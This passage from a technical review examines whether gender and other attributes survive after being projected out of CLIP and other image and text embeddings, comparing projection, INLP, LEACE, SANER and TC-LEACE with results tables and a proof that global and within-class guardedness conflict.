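| SFID | 52.8 | 41.6 | 86.8 | 13.6 | 41.1 | 67.2 |
| Partial removal | 56.5 | 40.1 | 90.4 | 11.8 | 39.7 | 74.6 |

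Search recall is the share of Flickr30K captions whose picture appears in the top five results. The last column covers only the five occupations whose pictures matched their prompts worst, which probably explains why even the uncorrected model made many errors there.

Calibration recovered about 1 to 3 points of usefulness but lost a little fairness. Partial removal kept nearly all the usefulness and was at least as fair as full projection on every measure except imbalance, where the two were practically equal. Some of partial removal's advantage may come from better prompts, since it removes only the differences between group prompts and averages several wordings for each group. The comparison doesn't include the right control, which would be full projection of those same differences.

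Hirota's team propose SANER (Societal Attribute Neutralizer), which is meant to remove an attribute such as gender from a text embedding only when the text does not specify it. The method trains a small network on 170,624 COCO captions about people. For each caption, it replaces words such as "woman" with "person" and trains the network to make the neutral caption's embedding equally similar to those of the female and male versions. A second loss keeps the original caption's embedding close to its initial value, which should preserve any gender specified in the caption. Training requires lists of gendered words but no labelled images.

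In the team's image-generation test, SANER reduced the imbalance for neutral prompts to 0.39, compared with 0.47 for full projection, and when a prompt stated a gender, every picture matched it. In occupation searches on FairFace, gender skew was 33.7 without correction, 37.4 with projection and 14.5 with SANER. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 0.2 points.

Conditional removal is clearly better than full projection for text on these tests. It is harder to apply to images because most portraits show gender, while a caption can leave it out. SANER edits only text embeddings.

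## What can still be read from embeddings after projection

In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg argued that projecting a gender direction out of word embeddings covers up gender bias without removing it. After projection, "nurse" may be no closer to "she" than to "he". But it can still lie near other words stereotyped as female, and a classifier can use that to predict whether it leaned toward "she" or "he" before projection.

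Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether INLP avoids this problem by removing many directions. They took the 7,500 most male-leaning and 7,500 most female-leaning words from the widely used GloVe word embeddings, added 7,500 neutral words, and ran 35 rounds of INLP. Before INLP, a linear classifier separated the male-leaning and female-leaning words perfectly. Afterwards, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the experiment with mean projection, the network reached 81.6%, so INLP's many extra directions gave no added protection against it.

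The labels in this experiment came from each word's position along "he" minus "she". The network had therefore recovered a word's approximate original position on this axis from the rest of the embedding, even though projection had removed the axis itself.

### Hidden attributes in face embeddings

He and colleagues ran a much larger test on images, using LEACE as the eraser. They paired attributes from CelebA, such as smiling and high cheekbones, and treated one as the class to predict and the other as the attribute to hide. They chose 100 pairs in advance and kept the 85 for which every test set had at least 100 images of each combination of the two attributes. The embeddings came from CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE, a vision model that learns by filling in hidden parts of images.

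The researchers fitted LEACE on one set of people, trained new probes on the erased embeddings of other people, and tested the probes on a third set. The table gives the range of average AUROCs across the four encoders.

| Probe for the hidden attribute after LEACE | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear, on the images used to fit LEACE | 0.500 |
| Linear, on new people | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Neural network, on new people | 0.863 to 0.903 |

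LEACE guarantees the first result, so only the other two are informative. The linear probe does slightly better than chance on new people because LEACE removes the difference between group means in a sample, which is not exactly the true difference. With $n$ fitting images in $d$ dimensions, a share $p$ of which have the attribute, the squared length of what remains is about

$$\frac{d-1}{n\,p(1-p)}$$

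in whitened coordinates. Each eraser here had about 93,000 fitting images in 768 dimensions. For an attribute that 20% of people have, the remainder would allow a linear AUROC of about 0.56 at most. More images would shrink this error, but they would not stop the neural network, which uses differences that equal means do not rule out.

### Leakage among images of the same class

If a person in CelebA has blond hair, one can guess that the person is a woman without looking at the embedding. He et al. therefore also measured how well a probe detects the hidden attribute among images of the same class. The probe receives the class label and is either linear or a neural network, whichever did better on validation images.

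| Encoder | Within-class AUROC after LEACE | Share of the original advantage over chance |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.900 | 96.3% |
| SigLIP | 0.899 | 95.5% |
| DINOv2 | 0.895 | 97.3% |
| MAE | 0.860 | 91.5% |

For CLIP, the average AUROC fell only from about 0.92 to 0.90. Most of the remaining information is nonlinear, since a linear probe that was given the class reached just 0.579. But in the third of pairs with the strongest association between class and attribute, the linear probe reached 0.619.

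Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, found a similar result on Waterbirds with features from a ResNet-50 image classifier. They scored how well probes detected the background, from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). LEACE lowered a nonlinear probe's score only from 79.8 to 74.6. The score for linear probes trained separately on landbirds and waterbirds fell from 85.7 to 72.4, even though a single linear probe for all birds scored below 10 after erasure. KRaM, a nonlinear eraser, lowered the nonlinear probe's score to 40.7, but a bird classifier trained on the erased features had a worst-group accuracy of 9.1%, compared with 56.5% on the original features.

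### Why an eraser cannot satisfy both conditions

An eraser can target linear guardedness over the whole dataset (global guardedness) or within each class. These two goals conflict when the class and the attribute are associated, as He and colleagues prove using one equation.

Let $q$ be the share of images in class 1, and let $\rho_1$ and $\rho_0$ be the shares of class 1 and class 0 that have the attribute $g$. After erasure, let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the mean embeddings of the two classes, and $c_1$ and $c_0$ the covariances between the embedding and the attribute within each class. Over all images,

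$$\operatorname{Cov}(x,g)=(1-q)\,c_0+q\,c_1+q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

Global guardedness makes the left side zero, and within-class guardedness makes $c_0$ and $c_1$ zero, so the last term must also be zero. If the attribute is more common in one class, $\rho_1-\rho_0$ is not zero, so $\mu_1$ must equal $\mu_0$. No linear classifier can then predict the class better than a constant guess.

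For example, suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, and 80% of the women but only 20% of the men are blond. The first coordinate of the embedding is 1 for blond hair and the second is 1 for women. The mean is $(0.8,1)$ for women and $(0.2,0)$ for men, so the difference is $(0.6,1)$. After LEACE removes this direction, the only readable quantity left is the first coordinate minus 0.6 times the second. An eraser that uses the difference between women and men of the same hair colour removes $(0,1)$ instead.

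| Portrait | Original embedding | Score left by global erasure | Score left by within-class erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond woman | (1, 1) | 0.4 | 1 |
| Blond man | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Dark-haired woman | (0, 1) | −0.6 | 0 |
| Dark-haired man | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

After global erasure, men and women both have an average score of 0.2. But women score 0.6 lower than men with the same hair colour, so anyone who knows the hair colour can tell gender from the score. Hair colour also becomes harder to read in the most common portraits, those of blond women and dark-haired men, because the gap between their scores shrinks from 1 to 0.4. After within-class erasure, women have a higher average score than men, 0.8 compared with 0.2, but the score gives no information about gender beyond what hair colour implies.

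An embedding that is fully independent of an attribute must still reveal it within classes if the embedding carries information about a class associated with the attribute. A better global eraser therefore can't remove the attribute within classes without also losing the class information. SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE that preserves the covariance between embedding and class, necessarily keeps some information about the attribute within classes.

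The shrinking gap may also explain why LEACE lowered worst-group accuracy from 56.5% to 13.7% in Pont and Garth's test. In their training images, 85% of pictures with water show waterbirds, compared with 2% of pictures with land. By the same arithmetic, global erasure would shrink the gap between waterbirds on water and landbirds on land by about 83%. Their method trains a small network to separate the class from the background before applying LEACE. It raised worst-group accuracy to 74.5%, but the nonlinear probe still scored 78.6.

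### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

He's team also tested a truly sensitive attribute, whether a patient had a chest tube. In this case, a hospital wants to share embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect collapsed lungs, without revealing which patients had a tube, since a tube is evidence of past treatment. The 19,237 X-rays come from a hospital in New Zealand. Of these, 1,423 show a tube, and most of those also show a collapsed lung.

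For this situation the researchers propose TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE), which removes the within-class covariances $c_0$ and $c_1$ and leaves the association that the diagnosis itself reveals. It removes at most two directions. Fitting it requires images labelled for both diagnosis and tube, but applying it to new images requires no labels. These are the AUROCs with RAD-DINO, a vision model trained on chest X-rays:

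| Probe | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube within each diagnosis, best probe | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube within each diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The LEACE embeddings would have passed two common checks. A linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting images. On new patients, the best probe without access to the diagnosis reached 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. But a probe with access to the diagnosis could detect tubes with an AUROC of 0.771.

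LEACE also made the diagnosis harder to read from the embeddings, as expected from the hair example. The AUROC of a linear probe separating treated collapsed lungs from X-rays with neither condition fell from 0.949 to 0.614. For untreated collapsed lungs, it fell only from 0.886 to 0.808. TC-LEACE avoided 76% of the overall loss in linear diagnostic accuracy with almost the same leakage, but a neural network can still recover the erased concept after either method.

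The estimates for patients with a tube but no collapsed lung are uncertain because each test set had only 34 such images. On CelebA, TC-LEACE helped mainly when class and attribute were strongly associated, and its advantage across all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

An older method, which uses each image's own tube label to subtract the average difference between the two groups, did worse than no erasure. With BiomedCLIP, a CLIP-style model for medical images, it raised a neural network's within-diagnosis AUROC from 0.803 to 0.946, while LEACE lowered it to 0.731. The subtraction probably adds label information to the embedding, as label-dependent erasers can.

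### What this implies for prompt-based projection

He et al. took CLIP's embeddings before the final projection into the joint space, so their CLIP results do not apply directly to the embeddings that zero-shot classifiers use. The projection is linear, so equal group means stay equal after it, but it could discard some of the nonlinear information about an attribute. SigLIP's image encoder has no separate projection layer, so the embeddings behind its result of 0.899 differ from those in the joint space only by rescaling to length 1. That result is the best indication that nonlinear information also survives in the joint space.

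Their erasers were also fitted to labelled images instead of prompts. Projecting out a prompt-derived direction usually leaves part of the difference between the group means, so a linear probe should recover more information about the concept after prompt-based projection than after LEACE. A neural network probably would too, since it can use the remaining difference in means as well as everything LEACE leaves.

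No one appears to have published an experiment that projects prompt-derived directions out of joint-space image embeddings and then trains a new probe for the attribute. Zhao and colleagues did a similar experiment in which they retrained probes on CLIP image embeddings, but they had found their directions with image labels rather than prompts. They acknowledge that a linear signal may remain when only a limited number of directions is removed.

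Projecting only the class prompts leaves the image embeddings unchanged, so attributes such as gender can be read from them as well as before. In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a single-layer classifier trained on CLIP embeddings of CelebA images recognised gender with an F1 score of about 0.99.

A future test should include a nonlinear probe, because a weak linear result is poor evidence that an attribute is absent. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on six CLIP-style medical models without erasing anything. On MedCLIP embeddings, a linear probe predicted patients' sex with an AUROC of 0.59, while a small neural network reached 0.94. On Biovil embeddings, the figures for race were 0.45 and 0.70. The 0.45 is below chance, which suggests that the linear probes were not all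 well fitted, so the comparison may exaggerate how much of the information is nonlinear.

### When the only reader is a fixed zero-shot classifier

Gender information that remains after projection may not matter to someone who only wants fairer zero-shot predictions. A two-class zero-shot classifier uses only the image embedding's dot product with the difference between the two prompt embeddings. In a 768-dimensional joint space, the 767 dimensions orthogonal to that difference can contain any amount of information about gender without affecting the classifier's predictions.

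A classifier does not necessarily use every attribute that can be recovered from its embeddings. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares classifiers trained on biased data, where the class usually matches a sensitive attribute, with classifiers trained on balanced data. Linear probes recovered the attribute about equally well from both, although the balanced classifiers had much higher worst-group accuracy. Removing the attribute's direction from the biased classifiers also left their performance unchanged. Sourget's team likewise caution that finding an attribute in an embedding does not prove that a classifier uses it as a shortcut.

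But the reply works only if the one similarity score the classifier uses is free of the attribute, and projection doesn't guarantee that. In an example from Gerych and colleagues, the prompt for "doctor" was more similar to pictures of male doctors than of female ones. The difference was 0.10 before projection and 0.05 after, and reached zero only after BendVLM's second step, which uses labelled images.

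For a fixed classifier, comparing average scores between groups within each class is a better test than training a probe. The incompatibility proof also applies to these scores, so when class and attribute are associated, the user has to choose between equal averages overall and equal averages within each class.

A fixed classifier can also be nonlinear. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained small neural networks on the original embeddings and kept them fixed while projecting concepts out of the embeddings. These networks can respond to nonlinear traces of a concept, which guarantees about linear classifiers don't cover.

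### Retrained classifiers, shared embeddings and new prompts

People often train new classifiers on CLIP embeddings, and these classifiers can learn to use any concept information that projection left behind. This may be why prompt-based projection lowered worst-group accuracy in Mertia and colleagues' UrbanCars test.

Language systems have the same problem. In *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection*, Dawkins (2021) trained systems to work out whom a pronoun refers to, using word embeddings with and without gender projected out. Dawkins tested them on sentences containing "he" or "she" and on sentences with no gendered words, such as "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful". The table shows how many points higher each system scored on sentences that fit a stereotype than on sentences that contradict it.

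| Word embeddings | Sentences with "he" or "she" | Sentences without gendered words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.0 | 17.4 |
| One gender direction projected out | 7.4 | 14.3 |
| INLP | 10.0 | 22.4 |

Projection greatly reduced the first kind of bias but not the second. Some of the remaining bias may come from another set of word embeddings that the systems also used, which Dawkins did not edit.

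Anyone who receives image embeddings can train any probe on them, and may already have labels for some of the people in the data. According to *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024), most methods for removing bias from CLIP edit only images or only text. Those that edit only text do not protect shared image embeddings. Before embeddings are released, He et al. recommend testing them with nonlinear probes within each class and reporting every class separately, because an average can hide a class in which the attribute is easy to detect. If nonlinear probes are a realistic threat, they suggest nonlinear erasure within classes or restrictions on who can use the data.

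**New prompts.** A new prompt changes a zero-shot classifier and can make it sensitive to concept information that the earlier projection left in the embeddings. Suppose image embeddings of women differ from those of men by $(0.8,0.6)$ on average, and projecting out a text direction reduces this difference to $(0,0.6)$. A glasses classifier whose two prompt embeddings differ by $(0.3,0)$ is unaffected by the remaining difference. A lipstick classifier whose prompt embeddings differ by $(0.1,0.4)$ scores women 0.24 higher than men on average, and part of that gap may have nothing to do with lipstick. Prompts about beards, make-up or gendered occupations are likely to cause the same problem, so a user who adds one has to compare the groups' scores again.
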